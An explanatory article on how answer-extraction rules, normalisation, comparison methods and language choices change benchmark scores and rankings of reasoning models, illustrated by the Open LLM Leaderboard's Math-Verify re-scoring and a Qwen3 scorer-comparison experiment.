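# How scoring rules and language choices change benchmark results for reasoning models

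## How a benchmark turns a model's output into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do and compare it with other models. GSM8K contains school math word problems, MATH contains harder math problems, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects with multiple-choice questions. The result is usually a single score, the share of questions the model answered correctly, which appears in product launches, public leaderboards and research papers.

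A benchmark score depends on the model, the software that extracts the model's answer from its text and checks it against the answer on file, and the language of the whole exchange. The choice of software and language matters most for reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of working, called the thinking trace, before their final answer.

A change of software or language can alter the scores with or without altering the ranking. If it lowers every model's score by ten points, the scores are off but the best model still ranks first, whereas a weaker model may take first place if only the best model loses ten points.

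### From question to extracted answer

A benchmark might ask for the probability that exactly one of two tosses of a fair coin lands heads. It would store `1/2` as its reference answer, the answer it treats as correct.

Researchers usually run the test with a harness, a program that automates every step from the question to the final score. lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* describes a pipeline in which the harness inserts the question into a template to make the prompt, sends the prompt to the model and collects the text that comes back. The prompt often includes a formatting instruction, such as to put the final answer in a box with `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX.

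The model starts its thinking trace. There could be zero, one or two heads, it writes, which makes three cases, so the answer is 1/3. Then it backs up: the three cases are not equally likely. The tosses can come out in four ways, two of them have one head, and the answer is 1/2. It closes the trace and writes its final answer, "2 of the 4 equally likely outcomes have exactly one head", followed by a sentence that might take any of these forms:

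- The answer is `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`.
- The answer is 0.5.
- The answer is one half.

Any maths teacher would give all of them full marks. Whether the benchmark does depends on its scorer, the whole procedure that turns an output into right or wrong. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the scorer as one function inside another:

$$E(q, r, a_{ref}) = \psi(\varepsilon(q, r),\ a_{ref})$$

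Here $q$ is the question, $r$ the response and $a_{ref}$ the reference answer. The inner function $\varepsilon$ extracts the part of the response that counts as the final answer. The outer function $\psi$ returns 1 if the extracted answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise.

Extraction usually relies on a regular expression, a search pattern for text. lm-evaluation-harness' *scoring and metrics* includes the example `The answer is (\d+)`, which finds those words and captures the run of digits right after them. Other rules take the contents of the last box or the last number in the text. These rules return the following for the final answer about the coin.

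| Last sentence of the final answer | `The answer is (\d+)` | Contents of the last box | Last number in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. | nothing | `\frac{1}{2}` | 2 |
| The answer is 0.5. | 0 | nothing | 0.5 |
| The answer is one half. | nothing | nothing | 4 |

Only two of the nine attempts produced usable answers. The wrong numbers are arguably worse than the blanks, because a blank shows up in the logs as a failed extraction, while the 0 looks like an ordinary mistake by the model and nobody investigates it. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing scorers, recommends keeping extraction separate from comparison so that developers can tell "found nothing" from "found something that did not match". That helps with the blanks but not with the 0.

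Extracting an answer from `\boxed{}` can fail when the answer itself contains braces. A simple pattern that stops at the first closing brace extracts `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, because that brace belongs to the fraction. NVIDIA's extractor counts opening and closing braces until they balance.

Looser rules can mark wrong answers correct. The last-number rule extracts a number from any text that contains a digit, and sometimes that number matches the correct answer by luck. If the correct answer to another question were 2 and the model boxed 1/2, the rule would extract the 2 from the denominator and mark the answer correct.

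### Why a thinking trace makes extraction harder

Older tests often didn't require the scorer to extract an answer from text. On a multiple-choice question, the harness could compare the probabilities the model gave to each option and take the highest. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method can't be used with reasoning models, because they need to write out their working to perform at their best. The scorer then has to search for the answer in a text that can run to thousands of words.

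Such a text tends to contain several candidate answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) describes long traces in which the model reaches a possible answer at more than one point and keeps reasoning. The coin trace has two, 1/3 and 1/2, and a rule that takes the first match picks 1/3 and marks the trace wrong. NVIDIA recommends taking the last marked answer instead, to avoid scoring an intermediate one. This is better, but it still fails if the model boxes 1/2 and then adds that for three tosses the probability would be a boxed 3/8.

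Self-correction can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Know When to Stop* (2026) uses the term "answer drift" for a trace in which an earlier candidate matches the reference answer but the last one does not. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) describes a stranger case, in which the trace wavers a lot and reaches the correct conclusion, but the final answer is wrong.

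Benchmarks usually count only a model's final answer, since a scorer that accepted any candidate in the reasoning trace would reward the model for listing guesses. But many extraction rules search the whole output. If the final answer is in an unexpected format, such a rule can miss it and extract a candidate that the model discarded in the trace. The benchmark score then mixes answers the model gave with answers it rejected.

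Evaluators cap the length of the output to save computing time, so some traces end before the model gives a final answer. Strict rules return nothing for these traces, while loose rules return a value from the unfinished reasoning. Under a loose rule, the coin trace would yield 1/3 if the cap fell early and 1/2 if it fell a few lines later.

Jo and colleagues describe models that answer multiple-choice questions with the text of an option rather than its letter, sometimes in a box and sometimes not, and that change format from one response to the next. If the coin question offered 1/2 as option B, a boxed 1/2 would be a clear answer, but a rule that searches for a letter would miss it.

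### Normalisation and three ways to compare

If extraction works, the scorer next normalises the answer by rewriting it into a standard form before comparing it. Typical steps remove spaces, dollar signs and the commas in large numbers, or turn `\frac{1}{2}` into `1/2`.

A scorer can normalise answers too little or too much. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) gives examples of a checker that accepts an expression but rejects the same expression with a full stop after it. One routine in NVIDIA's guide, meant for questions with short text answers, removes all punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". This is sensible for names and places, but in mathematics it turns `1/2` into 12 and −3 into 3, so the scorer would accept 12 as the answer to the coin question. NVIDIA advises normalising only those differences that the task defines as irrelevant.

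What remains is the comparison itself, and scorers have three main ways of doing it.

**String matching** checks whether two pieces of text are identical, character by character. String accuracy is the share of answers whose text matches the reference after normalisation. The method is fast, gives the same verdict every time, and anyone can read the code to find out why an answer failed. However, it does not check whether two answers have the same value. If the reference is `1/2`, it accepts a boxed fraction that normalisation has rewritten as `1/2`, but rejects 0.5 and "one half". A developer can add a list of accepted variants, but the list will never be complete. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) mentions rephrasings, decimals in place of fractions, and units that the writer left out because they were obvious.

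A **symbolic equivalence** check uses computer algebra to test whether two mathematical expressions are equal. The software parses both expressions and tests, for instance, whether their difference simplifies to zero. It can establish that x(x + 1) equals x² + x, and it accepts 0.5 for `1/2`. It rejects or fails on "one half" because the parser expects mathematical notation.

The parser is generally the weak point. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists pairs that an older checker failed to match, such as "k = 1" and 1. Checkers also sometimes crash or time out without giving a verdict. Xin counts these cases separately from rejections, because a checker that crashed on every input would otherwise appear never to accept a wrong answer.

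Rounding causes a different problem. Because 0.333333 is not exactly 1/3, developers allow a tolerance, which lets in some wrong answers. Xin gives the example of a checker that allows a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, and so accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. That tolerance is reasonable for a measured length but makes no sense for a counting problem. An algebra system also doesn't check whether the answer does what the question asked. If the task is to factorise x² + x, a model that copies x² + x back passes, because its answer equals the reference.

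**A model judge** is a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference. In *SciEGQA* (2025), the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns one word, "correct" or "incorrect". A judge can accept "one half", and it can find the final answer in a long response without an extraction rule. It can also match different names for the same thing, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Model judging is meant to measure semantic accuracy, the share of answers that mean the same as the reference.

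A language model used as a judge can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and there is no code to inspect for the reason. Its verdicts also depend on how researchers word its instructions. The judge prompt in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, for example, includes an instruction to reject an answer that is overly verbose and misses the key information. A judge given a different prompt might accept the same answer.

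Many scorers combine these methods. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) uses a program first and a judge only where the program finds a mismatch or an ambiguity. This keeps costs down and lets the judge accept correct answers that the program rejected, but wrong answers that the program accepted never reach the judge.

### Averaging, and what marking errors do to a ranking

Each question now has a mark of 1 or 0, and the score is the average of these marks. If the model answered each question several times, the harness first reduces the repeats to one mark per question. By default, lm-evaluation-harness counts only the first attempt, but it can also take a majority vote.

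On a benchmark of 500 questions, marking one correct answer wrong lowers the score by only 0.2 points. But if a model tends to write decimals and the reference answer is a fraction on 50 of the questions, string matching can lower its score by 10 points. Adding more questions of the same kind would not remove this error, because it is systematic. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that in medical research, such error would persist even in an infinitely large study.

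Marking errors come in two kinds. A false negative is a correct answer marked wrong, like "one half" under string matching. A false positive is a wrong answer marked correct, like 10,001 for 10,000. Let $t$ be the model's true accuracy, $b$ the false-negative rate (the share of its correct answers that the scorer rejects) and $a$ the false-positive rate (the share of its wrong answers that the scorer accepts). The scorer accepts a fraction $1-b$ of the correct answers and a fraction $a$ of the wrong ones, which gives

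$$\text{observed accuracy} = t(1-b) + (1-t)a.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the same relation in the vocabulary of medical testing, where $1-b$ is the sensitivity of the test and $1-a$ its specificity. Rearranged, it is a straight line in $t$:

$$\text{observed accuracy} = a + t(1-a-b).$$

A model that answers every question correctly scores $1-b$, where $b$ is the false-negative rate, and this ceiling matters more as models improve. At lower accuracies, false positives can push the score above the model's true accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' example, with a false-positive rate $a$ of 30% and $b$ of 10%, the score is too high for any model below 75% true accuracy and too low for any model above it. At exactly 75% the score is correct, although the scorer has wrongly rejected answers to 7.5% of the questions and wrongly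 accepted answers to another 7.5%. Because these errors can cancel out, a plausible score is weak evidence that the scorer marks answers correctly.

Suppose two models are graded by a scorer that never accepts a wrong answer, so $a$ = 0 for both. Model A has a true accuracy of 80% and model B has 72%. Model A often writes its answers in ways the scorer does not recognise, so the scorer rejects 20% of its correct answers. Model B follows the expected format, and the scorer rejects only 2% of its correct answers.

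- Model A scores 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%.
- Model B scores 0.72 × 0.98 = 70.56%, or about 70.6%.

Model A is eight points more accurate than model B but scores more than six points lower. With model B's score fixed at 70.56%, model A falls behind whenever its false-negative rate is above 11.8%, not only at 20%, since 0.7056 / 0.80 = 0.882.

If the scorer had marked 20% of each model's correct answers wrong, model A would have scored 64% and model B 57.6%, and the gap would have shrunk from 8 points to 6.4. When the error rates are the same for both models, the line has the same slope for each, so the gap is multiplied by $1-a-b$. The models keep their order as long as $a + b$ is below 1, and a scorer that fails this condition is no better than a coin toss.

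In studies that misclassify patients, EFSA notes, the measured effect usually moves towards zero when error rates are equal across groups. When they are unequal, the bias can go either way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) makes a similar point about model judges. If a judge's error rates differ between two models, a comparison can point in the wrong direction even after researchers use measured error rates to correct the scores. A low average error rate is therefore not enough to trust a ranking. Researchers need to know the error rate for each model, because models differ in the formatting habits that cause scoring errors.

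### Three languages and a confound

Everything described so far was in English. In a multilingual test, the prompt, the thinking trace, and the final answer may be in different languages, called the question language, the reasoning language, and the answer language.

A model's reasoning and final answer are often in different languages. According to *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), reasoning traces are mostly in languages with abundant training text, such as English or Chinese, while the final answer tends to be in the language of the question. The paper divides the work into understanding the question, reasoning in the dominant language and writing the answer in the language of the question, and a model can fail at any of these steps. For example, a model asked in French for the probability that a fair coin lands heads may reason in English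 and answer "un demi". This is another form of the correct answer that string matching and computer algebra will not recognise.

A model that scores lower in French than in English may not be worse at mathematics in French, because several things changed at once. A confound is a factor that varies together with the one being studied, so that its effect is mistaken for the other's. HealthKnowledge's *Role of chance, bias and confounding in epidemiological studies* gives an example: a study links alcohol to heart disease, but drinkers also tend to smoke, which itself raises the risk. Once researchers control for smoking, the link with alcohol may disappear.

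(Strictly, epidemiologists do not count a factor as a confounder if it lies on the causal path between the two things under study. A reasoning language that the model adopts because of the question language does lie on that path. The looser sense is the useful one for benchmarks, since either way a reader credits one language choice with the effect of another.)

Changing one language at a time separates the effect of the question language from that of the reasoning language. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) uses four settings: question and reasoning both in English, only the question in another language, only the reasoning in another language, and both in the other language. Comparing the all-English setting with the one that changes only the question isolates the effect of the question language. These comparisons work only if the model reasons in the requested language. A model instructed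 to reason in Thai may continue in English, so that a comparison meant to test Thai reasoning against English reasoning has English reasoning on both sides. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures language compliance, the share of outputs written in the requested language, alongside accuracy.

Even in a careful design of this kind, the scorer can still be a confound. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in both English and French. The scorer accepts no wrong answers in either language, but it rejects 2% of the correct answers in English and 20% in French, because it has no rule for answers like "un demi". The model then scores 78.4% in English and 64% in French, a 14.4-point gap caused entirely by the scorer.

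## A public leaderboard re-scores 3,751 models

A real scorer produced larger gaps on the Open LLM Leaderboard than the 14.4-point gap between English and French, which came from invented numbers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran this public ranking of them from 2023 to 2025. In February 2025 it replaced the leaderboard's maths scorer and re-evaluated 3,751 models. The average maths score rose by 4.66 points, but some families of models gained far more than others, which changed the ranking.

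### History: MMLU and DROP in 2023

Hugging Face started the leaderboard because developers often published scores without code that anyone could rerun, according to its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The leaderboard ran every model through the same harness, with the same questions in the same order. This made scores easier to compare, but it also meant that one fault in the harness could affect every model's score.

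The first problem users noticed was that LLaMA, a model from Meta, scored much lower on MMLU on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the paper and the leaderboard used different code to score the same multiple-choice questions. The original code, from the benchmark's makers at UC Berkeley, compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. The leaderboard's code compared the probabilities of the complete options, letter and text together. Stanford's HELM took the token (a word or piece of a word) the model was most likely to write next. If that token was anything other than the correct letter, such as "Zygote", the model got no mark, even if it ranked the correct letter above the other three.

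| Model | Original code | HELM | Leaderboard's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B beat LLaMA 65B by about four points on the leaderboard but trailed it by nearly eight under the original code. GPT-NeoX, the weakest of the three, scored higher on the leaderboard than under either alternative, so no fixed correction could convert one set of scores into another. The three programs also worded their prompts slightly differently, which may explain part of the gaps. Hugging Face switched to a newer version of the harness, whose developers had changed its MMLU code to match the original.

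DROP, a reading test whose questions often involve counting or sorting facts from a paragraph, had worse problems. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on it, including models that did well on the other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* traces this to two faults. Normalisation turned the reference answer 10 into 10.0 but left the model's 10 unchanged if a line break came straight after it, so the two did not match. The harness also cut off the output at the first full stop, so 12.25 became 12, and no model got any decimal answer right. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard instead of re-running more than half of the examples, which a proper fix would have required.

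### The required closing sentence

Hugging Face launched a second version of the leaderboard in June 2024, with six harder benchmarks. For maths it used MATH-Hard, the 1,324 problems in MATH with the highest difficulty rating. One problem defines a new operation # on the real numbers by three rules and asks for 11 # 5. The answer is 71.

Each prompt began with five solved problems, although Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* lists four. Every solution ended with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", and the model had to end its own solution the same way. The scorer searched for that sentence, extracted the text in place of [ANSWER], parsed it with the computer algebra program SymPy and compared the result with the reference answer.

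The format came from Minerva, a maths model that Google researchers described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). In their tests, the SymPy check raised the 62B version's score only from 26.5% to 27.6%. The leaderboard applied the same method to thousands of models that other people had trained, many of which presented their answers differently.

Correct answers went missing at all three steps: extraction, parsing and comparison. Hugging Face published examples of each.

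| Step | Model's text, or the pair to compare | Old scorer | Math-Verify, the new scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | So it's `\frac{1}{9}` | nothing | 1/9 |
| Extraction | Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars | nothing | 5 |
| Parsing | `(- \infty, -14) \cup (-3, \infty)` | nothing | both intervals |
| Parsing | `2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0`, in the required sentence | 0 | the whole equation |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | different | equal |
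| Comparison | {1} ∪ {1,4} and {1,4} | different | equal |

The extraction faults affected models that used their own answer formats. DeepSeek's models, for example, usually put the answer in a box, and the old scorer did not extract answers from boxes.

The parsing and comparison faults also affected models that followed the required format. The model that gave the equation followed it exactly, but the parser still reduced its answer to 0. Hugging Face's *evaluation guidebook* describes a test that used SymPy to compare each reference answer in MATH with itself. Only about 94% passed, because SymPy could not parse some valid expressions, such as the interval [0,1).

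### How Math-Verify works

Hugging Face wrote Math-Verify, an open-source library, to replace the old scorer. In another published example, a solution ends by giving a perimeter of `$14 + 7\sqrt{2}$` inches without the required sentence, and the old scorer returned nothing.

Math-Verify first looks for the answer. The library's documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, lists three kinds of text that can be extracted as an answer: LaTeX expressions, plain expressions such as 1/2, and literal strings such as the letter A. By default, Math-Verify looks for the first two. It tries a series of search patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the loosest. If a pattern matches in several places, it starts with the last one. It then tries to convert the match into a SymPy expression, and if that fails, it goes on to the next candidate. For the perimeter, the search ends at the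 LaTeX between the dollar signs.

Next it cleans up the text by dropping units, rewriting 10% as 0.1 and `\frac13` as 1/3, and reducing x = 1 to 1. It then parses the text using a grammar, a set of rules for how LaTeX expressions fit together. The result is a symbolic expression, which is a tree of operations, in this case an addition of 14 and the product of 7 and the square root of 2.

Math-Verify starts with the checks that need the least compute. It tests whether the two texts are identical after normalisation, then whether the expressions have the same structure, as a + b and b + a do. For numerical answers, it also tests whether the values agree to a chosen precision and whether their difference simplifies to zero. If the reference for the perimeter were 7(2 + √2), the text check would fail, but both expressions equal about 23.899 and their difference is exactly zero. The library compares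 finite sets element by element, intervals by their endpoints and matrices entry by entry.

The comparison function takes the reference answer first and the model's answer second, and swapping them can change the verdict. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, the function accepts the interval (1,2) as the model's answer, but if the reference is the interval, it rejects the inequality. Hugging Face made this check depend on order on purpose, because otherwise a model asked to solve an inequality could copy it from the question and be marked correct. Similarly, when the reference is 101, the function accepts the chain of equations a + 2z = 2z + a = 101, but when the reference is the chain, it rejects 101 alone. A developer who passes the two answers in the wrong order could mis-score some questions without getting an error message.

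Math-Verify has had faults too. According to its release notes, it merged separate boxes in a response until a fix on 4 February 2025, ten days before Hugging Face announced the new results. If a model boxed 1 and then corrected it to 2 in a second box, the library extracted {1,2} as the answer. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example of an answer that the library still rejected. The reference is a list of ten numbers, and the model put five of them in one box and five in another.

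Xin tested the library more systematically by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of the rewrites when it looked only for LaTeX and 53.8% when it looked only for plain expressions, and the two settings disagreed on 49.9% of them. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the LaTeX setting. Real models produce these variants less often than the test did, and Hugging Face recommends using both targets together, so we can't infer much about the leaderboard from these rates. But because the results depend on the settings, a paper that reports scores "with Math-Verify" should also give the settings.

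### What changed on the leaderboard

On average, models solved 61 more problems with the new scorer. The largest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where some models gained nearly 90 points. Hugging Face thinks this is because answers in these subjects are often sets or matrices.

Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled. If the answers that only Math-Verify accepted were correct, the old scorer had been rejecting more than half of the Qwen models' correct answers and nearly two-thirds of the DeepSeek models'. These false-negative rates differ between the two families, and both are far above the 20% in the earlier example of models A and B.

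The top 20 in maths changed a lot. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places, and nearly all the models right below them were derived from Qwen. In the overall ranking the top four stayed the same, while many models lower down rose 200 places or more. The overall score was the average of six benchmarks, so a gain of 4.66 points in maths added less than 0.8 points to it, and a gain of 30 points added 5. Five points can move a model past many others in the middle of the ranking, where scores are close together, but may not be enough to overtake the top models.

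Some of the gain may have come from wrong answers that Math-Verify accepted. Hugging Face published examples of recovered answers but no count of these errors. Research on similar checkers suggests that most of the gain was real. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies of such scorers, reports that at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, though the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average.

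### Was the format part of the test?

Users had complained about the maths scores for months. In July 2024, *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM* (invalid-access, 2024) pointed out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large Meta model, had scored only 2.72 out of 100. Another user, huu-ontocord, asked in *phi-3-small-128k MATH Lvl 5 is 0* about a Microsoft model with a score of zero. A maintainer re-ran the evaluation, got the same number and suggested that the benchmark was simply hard for the model, but the re-run used the same scorer, so it could not reveal a fault in the scoring.

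In September 2024 the user SandInTheDunes questioned Qwen's low score in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. The maintainers replied that the model had given good answers in the wrong format, and that they penalised this deliberately because they expected a good model to follow the format of the examples. The user argued that in practice people care about getting a good answer. The maintainers disagreed, saying that people do need models that can copy a format from examples, for instance to write out data in a particular way.

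They had a point, because a program that searches for a fixed sentence will fail if the model writes something else, however good its algebra is. The following month, the maintainers replied to ChuckMcSneed in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* that the test measured both mathematical ability and the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. They added that they were considering a looser format to focus on "true mathematical capabilities".

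A single score for both maths and format cannot show which one a model failed. When Hugging Face launched the second version, it noticed that chat versions of some models scored considerably lower in maths than the original models, and suggested that the extra training might have damaged their maths. The models may just have stopped using the closing sentence. The leaderboard also had a separate benchmark, IFEval, for following explicit instructions about format, so a model that ignored formats could lose marks in both IFEval and maths.

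The defence also covers only the extraction faults. Nobody argued that a model should lose marks for writing a union of intervals, or for giving an equation in exactly the sentence the scorer demanded, so repairing parsing and comparison was right on either view of the test. For extraction, a separate count of answers in the required format would have kept the information the maintainers wanted without affecting the maths score.

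### After the change

The new scores were not easy to reproduce at first. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user reports running one of the AceMath models through the public version of the harness, which still used the old exact-match metric. The model got 392 of the 1,324 problems right, or 29.6%, and the user could not reproduce the leaderboard score. According to the changelog for the harness's own *MATH* tasks, a Math-Verify metric was added on 21 February 2025, a week after Hugging Face's announcement. Since 21 August 2025 the harness has passed the model's whole response to Math-Verify's parser.

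The leaderboard is no longer active. On 14 March 2025, a month after the re-scoring, the Hugging Face user burtenshaw described it in a post as "completed, retired". Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it among archived projects, with more than 11,000 models evaluated since 2023.

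## One set of answers marked by three scorers

Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's extraction, parsing and comparison at the same time, so its results don't show how much of the average gain came from each. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a May 2026 post, partly separates these effects. It grew out of work on a method that trains models to reason more briefly, during which two scorers disagreed by about 20 points on the same saved outputs. The post compares three scorers on one set of outputs, and one model's score ranges from 18.55% to 96.35% depending on the scorer.

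### The experiment

The team used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two open reasoning models from Alibaba. Each model answered every problem eight times, giving 4,000 answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and 240 on each of the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a 30-problem American competition exam. The team prompted the models to end with a line giving the answer after the word "Answer:".

- Scorer A searches the last 300 characters for "Answer:", extracts what follows and compares it with the reference answer as text, after applying a fixed list of normalisation rules.
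- Scorer B does the same, but looks for a box if it finds no "Answer:".
- Scorer C is Math-Verify with its default extraction, which searches the whole response and checks symbolic equivalence.

| Model | Test | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
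| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

Scorer C's figures are the most believable. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the 8B model 97.4% on MATH-500, 76.0% on AIME 2024 and 67.3% on AIME 2025, all within about a point of C's figures. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8% and 70.0% on the two AIME exams.

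The choice of scorer also changed which model came first. On MATH-500, the 14B model led by 16.5 points under A but trailed by 6.4 under B and 1.8 under C. On AIME 2024, it trailed under A but led under B and C, though A's ranking there is based on 12 accepted answers for one model and 5 for the other.

### Splitting the gap

On MATH-500, scorer A accepted 742 of the 8B model's 4,000 answers, B accepted 3,126 and C accepted 3,854. The box rule raised the score by 59.6 percentage points, and switching to Math-Verify raised it by another 18.2. The post attributes the first gain to extraction and the second to comparison.

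C accepted answers that B rejected, including 0.5 for 1/2, 2√2 for √8 and ½(p − q) for (p − q)/2. Another was `\frac{1}{2}` written with a slightly different fraction command and brackets, which a longer list of normalisation rules would have matched. C also accepted x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)², which would be wrong if the problem asked for a factorised expression.

The second step changes extraction as well as comparison, because Math-Verify extracts answers in its own way. AIME gives a rough idea of how much extraction matters. Every AIME answer is an integer, so symbolic equivalence is almost never needed, yet moving from B to C still added 2.50 and 1.25 points for the 8B model and 3.33 and 1.67 for the 14B model. That is between three and eight answers per exam, and C probably gained most of them by finding or cleaning up the number better. If the effect on MATH-500 were similar, comparison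 would account for about 16 of the 18.2 points.

The share of the gap attributed to each change also depends on the order of the changes. If the team had given scorer A symbolic equivalence first, the gain would have been small because A had extracted so few answers to compare, and most of the gap would have been attributed to the box rule. A better summary is that a correct answer had to pass both extraction and comparison, and that on MATH-500 most of A's losses happened at extraction.

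### Why the answers were in boxes

Qwen3 learnt during training to put its final answer in a box. Qwen recommends prompting for this format in maths benchmarks, according to AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B GGUF*, a copy of the model card. The experiment's prompt specified an "Answer:" line instead. The model sometimes wrote both, but often wrote only the box.

The prompt and scorer A both come from DAPO-Math, a set of 17,000 problems for reinforcement learning in which a program rewards correct answers. *DAPO* (2025) explains that the developers converted every answer to an integer to avoid parsing errors. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question so that the answer became a + b + c. Comparing text works well for integers, and a model rewarded only for answers after "Answer:" soon learns to write that line. But MATH-500's answers include fractions, roots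 and even names, and the Qwen3 models in this experiment had not yet been trained this way.

*Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, an earlier post by the same team (Sang, Xu and colleagues), looked at extraction in more detail, using four Qwen3 models with thinking traces switched off. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer and the scorer looked for one, the models scored between 80.5% and 83.3% on MATH-500. With the "Answer:" prompt and scorer A, they scored between 39.1% and 60.4%. The 8B model ranked last of the four with the boxed format but first with the "Answer:" prompt and scorer A.

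The team then counted the correct boxed answers that scorer A had missed. These made up 18.1% of all outputs from the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, but only 2.7% from the largest, Qwen3-32B. Marking them correct raised the 4B model's score across the three tests combined from 35.6% to 53.7%, still far below the roughly 75% it reached with the box prompt. The team suggested that the unfamiliar instruction had also made the models reason worse.

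That may explain part of the gap, but the two settings also compared answers differently. The box setting used an equivalence function, while the "Answer:" setting required identical text, so some of the missing 20 points could be correct answers written in another form. In the later experiment, with thinking traces on, the 8B model had a very similar "Answer:" prompt and still came within about a point of Alibaba's own MATH-500 score under scorer C, so the instruction can't have hurt its reasoning much there.

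### An apparent gain from training

The team's training method, CRISP, uses two copies of the same model, a teacher that is instructed to be concise and a student that isn't. Training adjusts the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each next token, so the student learns to be brief without the instruction. The training doesn't check whether answers are correct. After 100 training steps, the 8B model's average response on MATH-500 fell from about 4,900 tokens to about 2,050.

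The team marked the trained models with the same three scorers.

| Scorer | 8B before | 8B after | Change | 14B before | 14B after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.4 | 35.05% | 84.17% | +49.1 |
| B | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.6 | 71.73% | 84.55% | +12.8 |
| C | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.4 | 94.53% | 91.00% | −3.5 |

Training the 8B model appears to add 66 points, add 7.6 points or lose 3.4 points, depending on the scorer.

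Most of A's jump comes from the trained model starting to write the "Answer:" line that the prompt asked for. Before training, B accepted 2,384 more of the 8B model's answers than A did, because those answers appeared only in a box. After training, the difference was 29.

It had also started writing plainer mathematics, such as 1/2 instead of `\dfrac{1}{2}`. The post attributes A's jump to this, but it fits B's smaller gain better. B could already find the boxed answers, and plainer notation made more of them match the reference text. The change could not raise C's score because C already recognised both forms.

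C's score fell because many of the trained model's responses gave the answer on an "Answer:" line, as the prompt had asked, without a box. Math-Verify's default settings miss plain-text names such as "Evelyn", directions such as "north" and multiple-choice letters, as well as sets written without LaTeX delimiters.

The team therefore built scorer D, which runs Math-Verify twice. The first pass is the same as C. The second puts whatever follows "Answer:" in a box and runs Math-Verify on it. The answer counts as correct if either pass accepts it. D recovered 129 of the trained 8B model's 4,000 answers, raising its score to 96.2%, and 219 of the trained 14B model's, raising its score to 96.5%. It added at most 0.73 points to the untrained models' scores.

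Under D, training lowered the 8B model's score by 0.1 to 0.9 points and raised the 14B model's by 1.2 to 1.9. Under C, training did not improve the 14B model's score. D has a weakness too, because it marks a response that boxes 12 and then ends with "Answer: 15" as correct if either number is right. The post doesn't report how often responses gave two different answers.

### What a before-and-after claim needs

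The post recommends using the same scorer for the original and the trained model. This prevents the worst mistake, which is comparing A's 18.55% before training with C's 93.00% after it and reporting a gain of 74 points. But it isn't enough, because B marked both versions of the 8B model the same way and still showed a gain of 7.6 points that D does not show.

Comparing one model before and after training also requires the scorer's error rates to stay the same, as comparing two models does. If D's verdicts are right, B rejected about 19% of the 8B model's correct answers before training and about 11% afterwards. The score from B rose because B rejected fewer correct answers, while the model's accuracy barely changed.

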